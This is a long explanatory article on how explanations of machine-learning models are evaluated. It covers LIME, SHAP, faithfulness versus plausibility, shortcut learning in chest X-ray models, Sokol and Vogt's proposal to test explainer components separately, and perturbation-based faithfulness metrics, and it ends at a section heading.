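# How explanations of AI models are evaluated, and the case for testing each part in its context of use

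## What is being judged when an explanation is evaluated

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning research that develops ways to explain why a model gave a particular output. A machine-learning model learns patterns from past examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, and the most accurate models often combine their inputs in ways that even experts struggle to follow. When a doctor, a judge or a bank uses such a model, somebody will want to know why it gave the output it did. Researchers have written dozens of explainers, which are algorithms that take a model and an input and produce an explanation of the model's output.

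In *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, Sokol and Vogt (2024) reviewed how researchers judge whether an explanation is good and concluded that the field has no agreed criteria or protocols for doing so. Part of the problem is that "good" can mean several different things. A small example illustrates most of them.

### Two explanations of one refusal

Someone who earns £30,000 a year applies for a loan. The applicant owes £8,000 on credit cards and has held the same job for six years. The bank's model gives the application a score of 0.38, the bank lends only at 0.50 or above, and so it refuses. (Most of these figures are invented.)

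A feature attribution can explain the refusal by giving each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. Suppose the average applicant scores 0.60. The attribution might then be −0.20 for income, −0.07 for the card debt and +0.05 for the steady job, which add up to the drop from 0.60 to 0.38.

A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) use examples such as an applicant who was refused a loan but would have been offered it with an income of £45,000. Their definition holds every other variable constant, and the ideal counterfactual changes the input as little as possible. One decision can have several counterfactuals. For example, a smaller rise in income might also be enough if the applicant paid off their credit cards. Wachter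 and colleagues think a varied set will often help more than the single smallest change, since people can change some facts about themselves more easily than others.

Both explanations can be correct, and they are useful for different things. The attribution shows the applicant that income weighed about three times as heavily as debt, but not how much more income would have been enough. The counterfactual gives that figure but omits debt. An applicant who wants to reapply next year probably needs the counterfactual, while an auditor who suspects that the model relies on the wrong features would start with attributions.

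### Why there is no answer key

The bank can check its model's predictions by waiting to see who repays, though only for the people it lends to. It has no similar way to check the −0.20 beside income. For that, it would need a record of how much income actually counted in the model's computation, and if it had that record, it wouldn't need the explainer.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, make this argument in general form. People cannot judge whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. For much the same reason, they cannot write labels for a test set. If a loan officer listed the features that ought to matter, comparing the attribution with that list would only measure its agreement with the officer. So researchers use proxies, which are more easily obtained measures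 that stand in for the quality they care about. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the proxies for language models rest on different assumptions, and the conclusions can vary by task and model.

Even full knowledge of the model does not always determine a single correct attribution. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example of a model that multiplies two numbers, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, with both inputs equal to 1. To score a feature, an attribution method has to compare its value with a replacement value, often called the baseline. If both replacement values are 0, replacing either input makes the output 0, so the inputs share the credit equally and each gets a score of ½. If the replacement value is 1 for the first input and 0 for the second, only the second input differs from its replacement,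 so it gets all the credit and the scores are 0 and 1. Both attributions are valid, because they compare the same input with different baselines. In the loan case, a comparison with the average applicant and a comparison with someone who only just got a loan could likewise give different scores without an error in either.

### How LIME and SHAP build an explanation

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It works with any model, because all it has to do is send inputs to the model and read the outputs. One of their examples is a classifier that sorts newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. To explain why the classifier put one message under atheism, LIME goes through these steps:

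1. Represent the input as parts that can be on or off. For a message, the parts are its words. For a photograph they are patches of similar pixels. For a loan application, LIME first cuts the numbers into ranges, so that a part might be "income between £25,000 and £35,000".
2. Sample variants of the input by switching off random selections of parts. LIME deletes the words, or greys out the patches, and does this thousands of times.
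3. Query the model on every variant and record its outputs.
4. Weight the variants by closeness, so that a message with two words missing counts for more than a message with half its words missing.
5. Fit a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the classifier near this one message. In LIME it is normally a weighted sum of a few parts, up to ten in most of the original experiments.
6. Show the surrogate's weights, for instance as a bar chart beside the message.

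In symbols, with $f$ for the classifier and $g$ for the surrogate, steps 4 and 5 look for the $g$ that makes this sum small:

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original message, $z$ is a variant, $z'$ is the same variant written as a list of ons and offs, and $D$ is a distance between messages. The width $\sigma$ controls how quickly a variant's influence falls with distance from the original. A limit on the number of non-zero weights keeps the surrogate short enough to read.

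The newsgroup classifier was right on 94% of held-out test messages. LIME gave weight to words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. When Ribeiro and colleagues tried the classifier on web pages about the same two subjects, its accuracy was 57.3%, so the explanation had revealed a real problem.

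LIME's inventors acknowledge some of its limits. If a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", no pattern of missing patches will explain it, because the colour is in every patch. And if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, no weighted sum will imitate it well. Each step of LIME also involves a choice that could be made differently. *bLIMEy* (2019) treats the representation, the sampling and the fitting of the surrogate as three replaceable modules, and *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) catalogues variants by the step they alter. One variant samples from a statistical model of the data instead of switching parts off at random, and others fit a decision tree instead of a weighted sum. A bad LIME explanation may therefore have any of several causes, which is one reason to test the parts separately.

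*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which also produces feature attributions. SHAP starts from the model's average output, 0.60 in the loan example, and adds the applicant's features one at a time, recording how much the expected output changes at each step. The size of a step can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over every possible order, and the scores then add up exactly to the gap between 0.60 and the applicant's 0.38. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of scores satisfies three conditions: the scores add up to the output, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. They also showed that LIME's regression gives these same scores if its closeness weights are replaced with a particular formula and its limit on complexity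 is dropped. The proof assumes that the meaning of "absent" has already been chosen. When income and debt are correlated in the data, for example, treating debt as absent could mean averaging over all possible debts or only over those typical of people with an income of £30,000, and the two choices give different scores.

### Four things that can fail separately

Suppose the bank's explanation leaves the applicant with a false idea of why the loan was refused. Sokol and Vogt distinguish four possible faults. The model may be poor and reject people who would have repaid. The explanatory insight, which is the raw content the explainer computes (here the three scores), may be wrong. The scores may be right but the explanatory artefact, which is the chart or sentence that presents them to the applicant, may be bad. Or the exchange with the user may fail because the applicant wanted to know what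 paying off the cards would do but couldn't ask.

None of these guarantees any of the others. A small decision tree is fully transparent, so a drawing of it is accurate by construction, but Sokol and Vogt cite evidence that such drawings mislead people into thinking the feature at the top is the most important. Roman and Arabic numerals can represent the same numbers, but long division is much harder with Roman numerals. Conversely, a clear and persuasive chart can display wrong scores. Sokol and Vogt consider effective but incorrect explanations dangerous, and correct but ineffective ones a waste of effort.

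A correct explanation of a bad model is probably the most likely to mislead an evaluator, because the model's faults look like faults in the explanation.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported neural networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the same way, with negative images from a single American hospital and positive images from a public collection that drew on figures in scientific papers. The networks did well on new images from those two sources, but their predictive performance fell by half on images from the Valencia region of Spain.

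To see why, DeGrave and colleagues made heatmaps, which colour the regions of an image that contribute most to the output. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often also highlighted arrows, other annotations and the laterality marker, the lettering near the edge of an X-ray that shows which side of the patient is left or right.

*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), from the US Food and Drug Administration, describes a plausible heatmap for pneumonia as one that highlights the areas of the lung where a radiologist would expect to see signs of the disease. A map that highlights the margin of the image doesn't fit that description at all, and a radiologist would find it absurd. But DeGrave and colleagues showed that the network was using the marker in the margin. When they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the marker typical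 of the positive collection raised the network's estimate that the patient had COVID-19, and the other marker lowered it. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does. Plausibility is how well it agrees with what people expect or know of the subject. As far as the marker goes, the heatmap was faithful and implausible, and the fault it exposed was the network's. (The swap vouches only for that region of the map. DeGrave and colleagues ran a separate check on the shoulders, which the maps also highlighted, and found that their position affected the output too.)

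A network may use the lettering on an X-ray because it indicates where the image came from. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, described this problem with pneumonia, which was present in 34.2% of the X-rays from one hospital system and 1.2% of those from another. Ranking patients by hospital alone would place a random pneumonia case above a random healthy one about 86% of the time. Their network could identify the source hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from these two systems. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, found signs of such shortcuts in a newer medical model trained on images and reports together. In one of their datasets, the images from one make of scanner have an "R" in the corner,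 but they could not tell whether the model was using the letter or the scanner's noise pattern.

A common way to score heatmaps is to measure how much the coloured region overlaps with the region an expert has outlined. The outline, which Lago and colleagues call "ground truth", shows where the disease is, and that may have little to do with what the model used. An evaluator who relied on overlap would have given the COVID-19 heatmaps low scores, and might have preferred an explainer that coloured the lungs regardless of what the network did. Lago and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping fidelity to the model as a separate criterion.

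Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about the opposite case, an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but false account of the model's reasoning. They also show that an explanation can help people without being faithful. An explainer could highlight random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the predictions that came with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

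### Three levels of evaluation

An explanation can be useful without being faithful, or faithful without being useful, so an evaluator has to decide what kind of evidence to collect. That decision depends partly on budget. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) provides the standard classification, which sorts evaluations by who takes part and how realistic the task is.

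Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no human subjects. The researcher picks a formal property as a proxy for the quality of an explanation, such as the number of features in it or the accuracy with which a surrogate imitates the model, and computes it. This costs little, needs no ethics approval, and can be repeated on as many models and datasets as computing time allows. How much the result reveals about an explanation's value depends entirely on the proxy. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend the method mainly where earlier experiments with people have validated the kind of model or measure, and also for immature methods or where experiments on people would be unethical.

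Human-grounded evaluation uses real people on simplified tasks. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, or predict the model's output from the input and the explanation, a task called forward simulation. They don't need expertise, so researchers can recruit many of them without paying for specialists. The results help answer general questions, such as which kinds of explanation people can absorb quickly, but they do not show that an explanation would help a radiologist make better diagnoses.

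Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing all or part of their real task. For example, a study might measure how much explanations help doctors diagnose patients, compared with explanations from another person. This method gives the most direct evidence, but it requires the most expert time and careful design. Sokol and Vogt find that the results tend not to carry over to other settings. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) reports that researchers in natural language processing seldom attempt it because it is slow and each study serves only one application.

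The original tests of LIME covered two of the three levels. For the functionally-grounded test, Ribeiro and colleagues built simple models that used at most ten features for any input, so that the right answer was known. LIME recovered more than 90% of those features on average, which is a good result, but these models hardly needed an explainer. For the human-grounded test, they deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Of 27 graduate students who looked at ten of its predictions, 10 trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The change is large, but the students were seeing the same ten pictures a second time, and no comparison group looked again without explanations. There was no application-grounded test. The paper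 opens with a doctor considering a model's diagnosis of flu, but no doctors took part in the experiments.

The classification sorts studies by participants and task, but not by the quality they measure. Choosing the better of two explanations and forward simulation are both human-grounded, but the first mostly measures plausibility, while the second requires participants to have learned enough about the model to predict its output. A good result at one level also does not imply a good result at the next. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed the question of which proxies suit which real applications as an open problem. They proposed answering it with a large table of methods against tasks, where each cell would be filled in by an experiment on the real task, and they expected the table to be expensive.

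## Dividing an explanation system into parts and testing each one

The table that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed would record how well each explanation method does on each task. A low score would show that a method had failed but not why, because a method such as LIME consists of several steps and any of them could have caused the failure. Sokol and Vogt therefore propose testing the steps separately, then in combination, and finally as a complete system in the setting where people will use it.

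### The case for testing parts

Sokol and Vogt based the proposal on a literature review, in which they identified five problems. The most obvious is that evaluations contradict each other. Explanations helped people in some studies, made no difference in others, and sometimes led to worse decisions. Even AI experts misread the output of popular explainers.

Sokol and Vogt think much of this disagreement comes from context, which researchers rarely consider when they choose a measure. Two studies of the same chart can reach different conclusions because the participants had different tasks. Researchers also tend to oversimplify how people explain things. An explanation between two people often starts with a surprise and continues with questions and corrections until both see the matter in roughly the same way. Most evaluations only show participants a finished chart, and there are hardly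 any methods for testing the whole exchange.

Researchers treat an explainer as a single block and often use its default settings, although many explainers consist of replaceable parts. They also pay little attention to how good the explained model is, so they may blame the explainer for the model's faults.

Sokol and Vogt set out three principles for evaluating explanation systems. Evaluators should identify the parts of the system that have separate jobs and work out how they depend on each other. They should test those parts alone, in groups and all together, using algorithmic tests for the technical parts and user studies for the parts that people see. They should also choose criteria that suit the context in which the system is deployed.

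One reason to test each part separately is to save time and money. A researcher can compute another algorithmic measure after an experiment is over, but can't easily bring the participants back. If the explainer turns out to produce wrong scores, a study of how applicants used those scores is probably wasted.

### The comparison with software testing

Sokol and Vogt compare their approach to software testing. Unit tests check single components, integration tests check groups of components, system tests check the complete application, and acceptance tests check whether the application meets its users' needs. For the bank, a unit test could check whether the explainer's way of "removing" income hides it from the model. An integration test could run the removal, the sampling and the surrogate together on a model so simple that the tester already knows the right scores. A system test could follow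 real applications from the bank's database to the letter the applicant receives. An acceptance test could check whether applicants who have read the letter know what to change before they reapply.

Testing each part separately partly gets around the lack of an answer key, because several parts of an explainer have narrower jobs that a tester can check. A surrogate should reproduce the model's outputs on the sampled variants, and the tester has both sets of outputs to compare. A removal step should leave the model unable to recognise what was removed, and the model's output gives some indication of whether it still can.

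Other parts can't be checked like a unit test, because a unit test needs an expected result and some choices inside an explainer have no correct value. Sarpong and Commey organise attribution methods around five such choices, including the replacement value and the sample of nearby inputs, and argue that every attribution method depends on such assumptions. A test can show that the bank's software correctly compares an applicant with the average applicant, but somebody has to decide whether the applicant needs that comparison. The context therefore has to supply part of the specification, which is a better argument for Sokol and Vogt's third principle than the observation that users differ.

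Separate tests matter most for explanations that are effective but incorrect, the combination that Sokol and Vogt consider dangerous. Suppose the bank's chart is clear and convincing, but a bug in the explainer makes card debt look more important than income. The applicant pays off the £8,000, reapplies and is refused again. If the scores had been right and the chart unreadable, the applicant would at least have known that they didn't understand it. A user study may well miss the bug, because people can find a chart clear and trust the model more whether or not the scores are right. Sokol and Vogt point out that giving people an explanation can increase their trust even when it has no useful content. An algorithmic test of the scores could catch the bug but would miss an unreadable chart.

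Sokol and Vogt also think their framework makes it easy to tell whether a user rejects a correct explanation because the model relies on a spurious pattern, like the lettering on the COVID-19 X-rays, or because the user has a mistaken idea of the subject. This seems too optimistic. Testing the explainer separately can show that the explanation reflects the model, but not whether the model or the user is right about the world. Finding that out for the X-rays took new images from another region.

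### A model that needs two segments

A very small example shows how faults in different parts affect the results. Suppose a model outputs 1 if two segments of an image, A and B, are both visible, and 0 otherwise. An explainer built like LIME tries the four possible variants once each, gives them equal weight, and fits a weighted sum:

$$g(a,b) = w_0 + w_A\,a + w_B\,b$$

Here $a$ is 1 if segment A is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and $b$ is defined the same way for segment B. The model outputs 1 for the complete image and 0 for the other three variants. In a balanced sample like this one, the weight of A is the average output with A visible minus the average output with A hidden, which is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. B has the same weight. The intercept $w_0$ must be −0.25 for the surrogate's average output to match the model's average of 0.25.

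The surrogate therefore outputs 0.75 for the complete image, 0.25 when one segment is visible and −0.25 when neither is. Each output is wrong by 0.25. A common measure of fit, $R^2$, compares the squared errors with the variation in the model's outputs:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{4 \times 0.25^2}{0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2} = 1 - \frac{0.25}{0.75} = \frac{2}{3}$$

Someone who saw the weights 0.5 and 0.5 would probably think that either segment alone gets the model halfway to an output of 1, when it actually has no effect. A decision tree can fit the same four samples without errors by outputting 0 if A is hidden and letting the output depend on B if A is visible. Only the surrogate changed, so it was the source of the error.

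Now suppose that the explainer hides a segment by painting it grey, and that the model responds to a grey patch as if it were segment B. Hiding B this way no longer changes the output, which stays at 1 as long as A is visible. The weighted sum fits these outputs perfectly ($R^2 = 1$), with weights of 1 for A and 0 for B. The explanation is now wrong about B, but a tester who looked only at the fit would prefer it to the previous one. A decision tree wouldn't help, because it would fit the same misleading outputs. To find the fault, the tester has to examine the replacement step, for instance by covering B with several colours and checking whether the model's output depends on the colour.

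Sampling can also distort the weights. Suppose the grey fill works properly, but the random sample contains three copies of the variant with only A visible and one copy of each of the others. The model still treats A and B identically, yet the weights become 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B.

| What the explainer does | Weight of A | Weight of B | $R^2$ | Where the fault is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits a weighted sum to four balanced samples | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | Surrogate |
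| Uses a fill that the model treats as segment B | 1 | 0 | 1 | Replacement |
| Samples "only A visible" three times | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.64 | Sampling and surrogate together |

The unbalanced sample does harm only because a weighted sum cannot fit this model. A decision tree would make no errors even with the extra copies.

### Changing one part of LIME at a time

Researchers have found the same kinds of faults in real explainers. Sokol and Flach (2024), in *Interpretable representations in explainable AI*, tested how LIME hides parts of an image. By default, LIME paints each hidden segment in its average colour. In their example, a network classified a photograph as an Eskimo dog with 84% probability. They divided the photograph into 11 segments and hid all but one. With average colours, the probability fell only to 78%, because the result looked like a blurred version of the original. It fell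 to 56% when they gave each segment a random colour, which left the outlines visible, and to 15% when they used black.

They then repeated the test on a larger set of photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. They divided each image into 5 to 40 segments, hid progressively more segments, using 100 random patterns at each step, and measured the squared change in the probability of the original class. Filling each segment with its average colour hid less than any other fill, and the gap widened as the segments got smaller, because a small patch is already close to one colour. The single-colour fills all did about equally well.

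This is a unit test in Sokol and Vogt's sense because it involves no surrogate, importance scores or users. It assumes that a larger change in the output means the fill removed more information. However, some of the fall to 15% may instead occur because a mostly black picture is unlike anything the network saw in training. Still, a fill that leaves the probability at 78% has clearly not removed the dog.

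The way LIME divides an image matters as well. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) changed only this step, using a model that sorts scanned documents into types such as invoices, budgets and forms. LIME usually divides an image into patches of similar pixels, called superpixels, which suit photographs but tend to cut a page of text into irregular fragments. The researchers compared two superpixel methods, Quickshift and SLIC, with a plain grid of 16 rectangles and with boxes that text-recognition software drew around the text.

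The surrogate's $R^2$ was 0.39 with Quickshift and 0.22 with SLIC, compared with 0.51 with the grid and 0.56 with the text boxes. Telnoff and colleagues then blacked out each page, restored its regions in order of importance, and measured how quickly the model's confidence recovered. On this measure, where higher is better, Quickshift scored 0.08, SLIC 0.37, the grid 0.59 and the text boxes 0.76. Repeated runs also agreed with each other more closely when they used the grid or the text boxes.

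The grid takes no account of where the text is, so its good results suggest that part of the improvement came simply from having fewer regions. But the text boxes had another advantage. Earlier researchers had found that models trained on these documents often rely on identification codes printed on the page. Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 documents and found 15 in which the text-box version ranked the code as the most important region. SLIC put the code among its top five regions in only 5 of those 15, and in the other 10 its average rank was about 39th. Someone using the superpixel version would probably have missed the shortcut. (The comparison is somewhat generous to the text boxes, because it leaves out any documents where only SLIC ranked the code highly.)

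LIME's representation causes a different problem for tables of numbers. When LIME replaces the loan applicant's income with a range, such as £25,000 to £35,000, it puts everyone outside the range in one group, whether they earn £15,000 or £90,000. The sign of the explanation can then depend on the mix of incomes in the sample, even when the model and the applicant stay the same. Suppose the model scores people inside the range at 0.38, poorer people at 0.20 and richer people at 0.80. If the sample contains equal numbers of poorer and richer people, their average score is 0.50, and being in the range appears to lower the score by 0.12. If it contains three poorer people for every richer one, their average is 0.35, and being in the range appears to raise the score by 0.03.

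Sokol and Flach showed algebraically that the weights of a linear surrogate depend on these counts, and warned that someone could exploit this to manipulate an explanation. They recommend decision trees, which can both choose the ranges and serve as the surrogate. An earlier version of the paper, *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* (2020), compared trees with LIME's usual practice of splitting each feature at its quartiles. On house prices, a tree with 80 groups separated high and low values better than the 441 groups that the quartiles produced. On diabetes records, a tree needed 224 groups to do better than the quartiles did with 428. These experiments used the true values in the data instead of a model's predictions, so they support using trees to divide up data but don't test the resulting explanations.

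### Parts that work alone and fail together

These experiments each change only one part, but Pihlgren and Främling (2024) changed several at once in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*. They built more than 300 image explainers by combining different ways to divide the image, choose the samples, hide the segments and calculate the scores. They ran each one on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with three networks, which took almost a billion calls to the models.

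Each explainer was graded by hiding the pixels of an image in steps and recording the network's average output. The grade is the average when the least important pixels are hidden first minus the average when the most important are hidden first, in percentage points. The formula that calculates the scores, which papers usually present as the main invention, mattered relatively little. With a plain grid and one score per segment, the formulas of LIME, SHAP and two other methods got grades between 14.5 and 15.9. With SLIC segments and scores that varied smoothly from pixel to pixel, the same four got between 17.6 and 18.8, so even the worst formula in this setup did better than the best one with the plain grid.

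SHAP's formula even did better with purely random samples than with samples chosen roughly as SHAP normally chooses them, scoring 22.3 rather than 17.3 with 400 samples each. Pihlgren and Främling conclude that researchers who compare the original versions of these methods may credit the formula for a difference that comes from another part.

The most useful result for judging Sokol and Vogt's proposal is that LIME's formula and small random samples each worked with other parts but failed together. With 50 random samples, LIME's formula got a grade of only 6.8, while two simpler formulas that average the outputs got 16.0. LIME's formula got 13.3 or more with about 50 samples chosen systematically, and 25.8 with thousands of random ones, the highest grade of any formula in that comparison.

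The failure probably occurred because the surrogate had about as many unknowns as samples. Each image had about 49 segments, so a weighted sum had about 49 weights and an intercept to estimate from 50 random samples. Least squares can then match almost any set of outputs exactly, including effects that have nothing to do with individual segments, and the $R^2$ would be at or near 1. A tester who had approved the samples and the formula separately would not have expected the failure, and the surrogate's fit would not have revealed it.

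Telnoff and colleagues report a similar case. When they added the rest of the page to the text boxes as one extra region, they got the highest $R^2$ in their comparison, 0.57, but the same version did worst when they removed the regions in order of importance.

Sokol and Vogt allow for this, because their second principle includes tests of groups of parts and of the whole system. But the number of groups makes such testing difficult. Pihlgren and Främling needed a billion model calls for one type of data and one measure of quality, and they caution that nobody knows whether that measure corresponds to usefulness for people. The measure also covers pixels with an average colour, much as the explainers do. If a network mistook that colour for part of the image, as in the two-segment example, the mistake would affect both the explainer and the test, and the wrong explanation would score well.

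Some explainers can't be divided cleanly into parts. The original version of RISE, one of the methods in the study, shifts its masks by a few pixels from sample to sample. This works with RISE's own formula but not with the others, so Pihlgren and Främling had to leave the shifting out.

Even when researchers can separate the parts, they can compare them badly. *bLIMEy* describes an attempt to improve LIME for tables by replacing its sampling step. The experiments also switched off the step that cuts numbers into ranges, so they compared the new sampler with a version of LIME that was missing a part. *Which LIME should I trust?* describes a variant called Sig-LIME that changes both the sampling and the surrogate. If Sig-LIME does better than the original, that comparison alone can't show which change was responsible.

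### Two shortcuts

Sokol and Vogt hope that their approach will save work as well as improve results. For example, they say transparent models, such as small decision trees, would need only user studies, because the explanation is the model itself and so is bound to be accurate. A new algorithm for producing counterfactuals would need only algorithmic tests, because researchers have already tested counterfactual explanations with people.

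The case for skipping accuracy tests on transparent models is fairly strong, but it depends on what the explanation contains. Sokol and Vogt cite evidence that people find linear models confusing and misread drawings of decision trees. They would keep the user studies, so this evidence doesn't refute them, but it does suggest that people draw conclusions the model doesn't directly display. Suppose the bank used a plain weighted sum that adds 0.00001 to the score for each pound of income and 0.01 for each year in the same job. An extra £20,000 of income raises the score by 0.20, while five extra years in the job raise it by only 0.05. But a reader might think that years in the job matter more, because the number for them is a thousand times larger. If the bank rescales the numbers to prevent this misunderstanding, or uses a large decision tree and prints only the top few branches, it adds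 a step that could introduce errors and needs its own test, even though the model is transparent.

The shortcut is harder to defend for counterfactuals. An algorithmic test can check the basic requirement that the model approves the loan when the income is changed to £45,000. It can also check that the change is small and doesn't require the applicant to become younger. But only a study with people can show whether such measures agree with how users rate a counterfactual.

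Sokol and Vogt support their claim that people have already tested this type of explanation thoroughly by citing a review of social science research, much of which deals with how people explain things to each other. Elsewhere in the paper, they stress that user study results tend not to carry over to new settings. They also cite work on how the direction of a counterfactual (whether it describes a better or a worse outcome) affects users' behaviour. A new algorithm may well produce counterfactuals that differ from the old ones in such ways.

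Developers may also assume that a method needs no further testing because it has been tested before. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) criticises papers that treat a method as intuitively clear because its explanations are short or in ordinary language, and reports that experts can greatly overestimate how well they understand a method they helped to design. Reusing an earlier user study is easier to defend if the new counterfactuals look much like the ones in that study and the users and task are similar.

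### What has come of the proposal

Sokol and Vogt's paper is conceptual and contains no experiment. They state that the framework doesn't prescribe a workflow, and they leave templates, protocols and study designs for future work. More than two years later, nobody seems to have tested a single explanation system at every level, from separate parts to real users.

Several later papers cite the proposal for a narrower point. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, cite it to support the view that explanations depend on context. They give designers a series of questions about who needs an explanation, what it should cover and how to deliver it, and work through an imaginary case. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) contains a similar guide, in which the design of the explanation depends on the medical setting and the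 AI system, and the evaluation depends on all three. Both would help someone apply Sokol and Vogt's third principle, but neither divides an explainer into parts.

*XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) cites Sokol and Vogt on the limits of algorithmic measures but takes nearly the opposite approach. It uses a large language model to play a role, such as a manager or an end user, and rate a complete explanation on eight qualities. Sokol and Vogt had doubted that simulated users could give meaningful results. The model's ratings followed human ratings fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.69, so that doubt may have been too strong where people's impressions are concerned. But one of the eight qualities is faithfulness, which the language model can't check because it is given only the explanation, the prediction and some of the input, and can't run the explained model.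 Human raters would have the same difficulty, so agreement with them is weak evidence that the faithfulness ratings are right.

The best support for testing parts comes from independent work by Pihlgren and Främling and by Telnoff and colleagues. Neither group cites the proposal, and both found that a seemingly minor step had a large effect. *XAI-Units* (2025) uses the term "unit test" differently. It runs complete attribution methods on small handmade models, each built to show one kind of behaviour, so the unit is a behaviour of the model and not a part of the explainer. Sokol and Flach argue explicitly for measures of individual components, but Sokol is an author of both papers, and an early version of the experiments dates from 2020. All of this work concerns the technical side, and there is much less evidence that developers can test charts and conversations independently of the algorithm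 behind them.

Sokol and Vogt propose a shared library of tested parts. Developers would assemble an explainer for their own problem from parts such as a segmentation method, a sampler and a chart, then test it and add it to the library. Some of the code already exists in a Python package that provides LIME's steps as separate modules, which Sokol and Flach used for their experiments. Compiling a record of how each module performs, and under what conditions, would be much harder.

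SLIC illustrates the difficulty. Pihlgren and Främling found that it did clearly better than a grid on ImageNet photographs, but Telnoff and colleagues found that a grid gave a surrogate with more than twice the $R^2$ than SLIC did on scanned documents. The two studies also differed in the number of segments, the fill and how they smoothed the edges. A developer choosing between SLIC and a grid would need to know these details, and would probably have to repeat the comparison for new data such as photographs of handwritten forms.

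## Testing faithfulness by removing or changing inputs

Researchers most often test faithfulness with proxies that change the input, as Pihlgren and Främling did by hiding pixels and Telnoff and colleagues did by restoring regions of a page. Removing a feature should change the model's output if the model relied on that feature, and leave the output unchanged otherwise. The tester therefore needs only the model and some way of removing features.

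The measures differ in which features they remove, what they replace them with and how they turn the model's outputs into a score. Any of these choices can change which explainer scores best.

### How the measures work

A tester draws a deletion curve for an image in four steps:

1. Rank the pixels by the scores that the explainer gave them.
2. Replace the highest-ranked batch of pixels, for instance with black, and record the model's score for the class it originally predicted.
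3. Replace the next batch and record the score again, until nothing of the original image remains.
4. Plot the scores and calculate the area under the curve.

A good ranking makes the score fall quickly as pixels are replaced, so a smaller area under the curve is better. An insertion curve starts from a fully replaced image, usually a blurred copy, and restores the pixels in the same order. The score should then rise quickly, so a larger area is better.

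Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, put eight measures of this kind into a common notation. Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for the class it predicted for the input $x$, and let $S_k$ be the $k$ highest-ranked of $d$ features. Write $x_{\setminus S}$ for the input with the features in $S$ replaced, and $x_S$ for the input with everything except $S$ replaced. The two areas are then roughly

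$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} s(x_{\setminus S_k}), \qquad \text{Insertion} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} s(x_{S_k})$$

An older variant, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), averages the drop in score, $s(x) - s(x_{\setminus S_k})$, instead of the remaining score. The original version divides an image into 9 × 9 pixel squares and fills them with random values.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency come from ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of language-processing models. Both test a single set of words $R$, such as the 10% with the highest scores:

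$$\text{Comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{Sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x_R)$$

High comprehensiveness means the model's score falls when the words in $R$ are removed. Low sufficiency means those words alone keep the score close to its original value, so lower is better, despite the name. ERASER also averages each measure over sets of different sizes, from 1% to 50% of the words.

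All of these measures use only the order of the features. Infidelity also tests the size of the scores. The tester makes a random change $I$ to the input, uses the attribution $\phi$ to predict how much the output will change, and squares the error:

$$\text{Infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top} I - [\,s(x) - s(x - I)\,]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

If the change simply switches some features off, $\phi^{\top} I$ is the sum of their scores. Faithfulness correlation makes a similar comparison. The tester replaces many random sets of features, all of the same size, and correlates the drops in output with the sums of the scores:

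$$\text{Faithfulness correlation} = \operatorname{Corr}_{S}\Bigl(\sum_{i \in S} \phi_i,\; s(x) - s(x_{\setminus S})\Bigr)$$

Doubling every score in an attribution leaves this correlation unchanged but usually changes the infidelity.

### Opposite results from the same model

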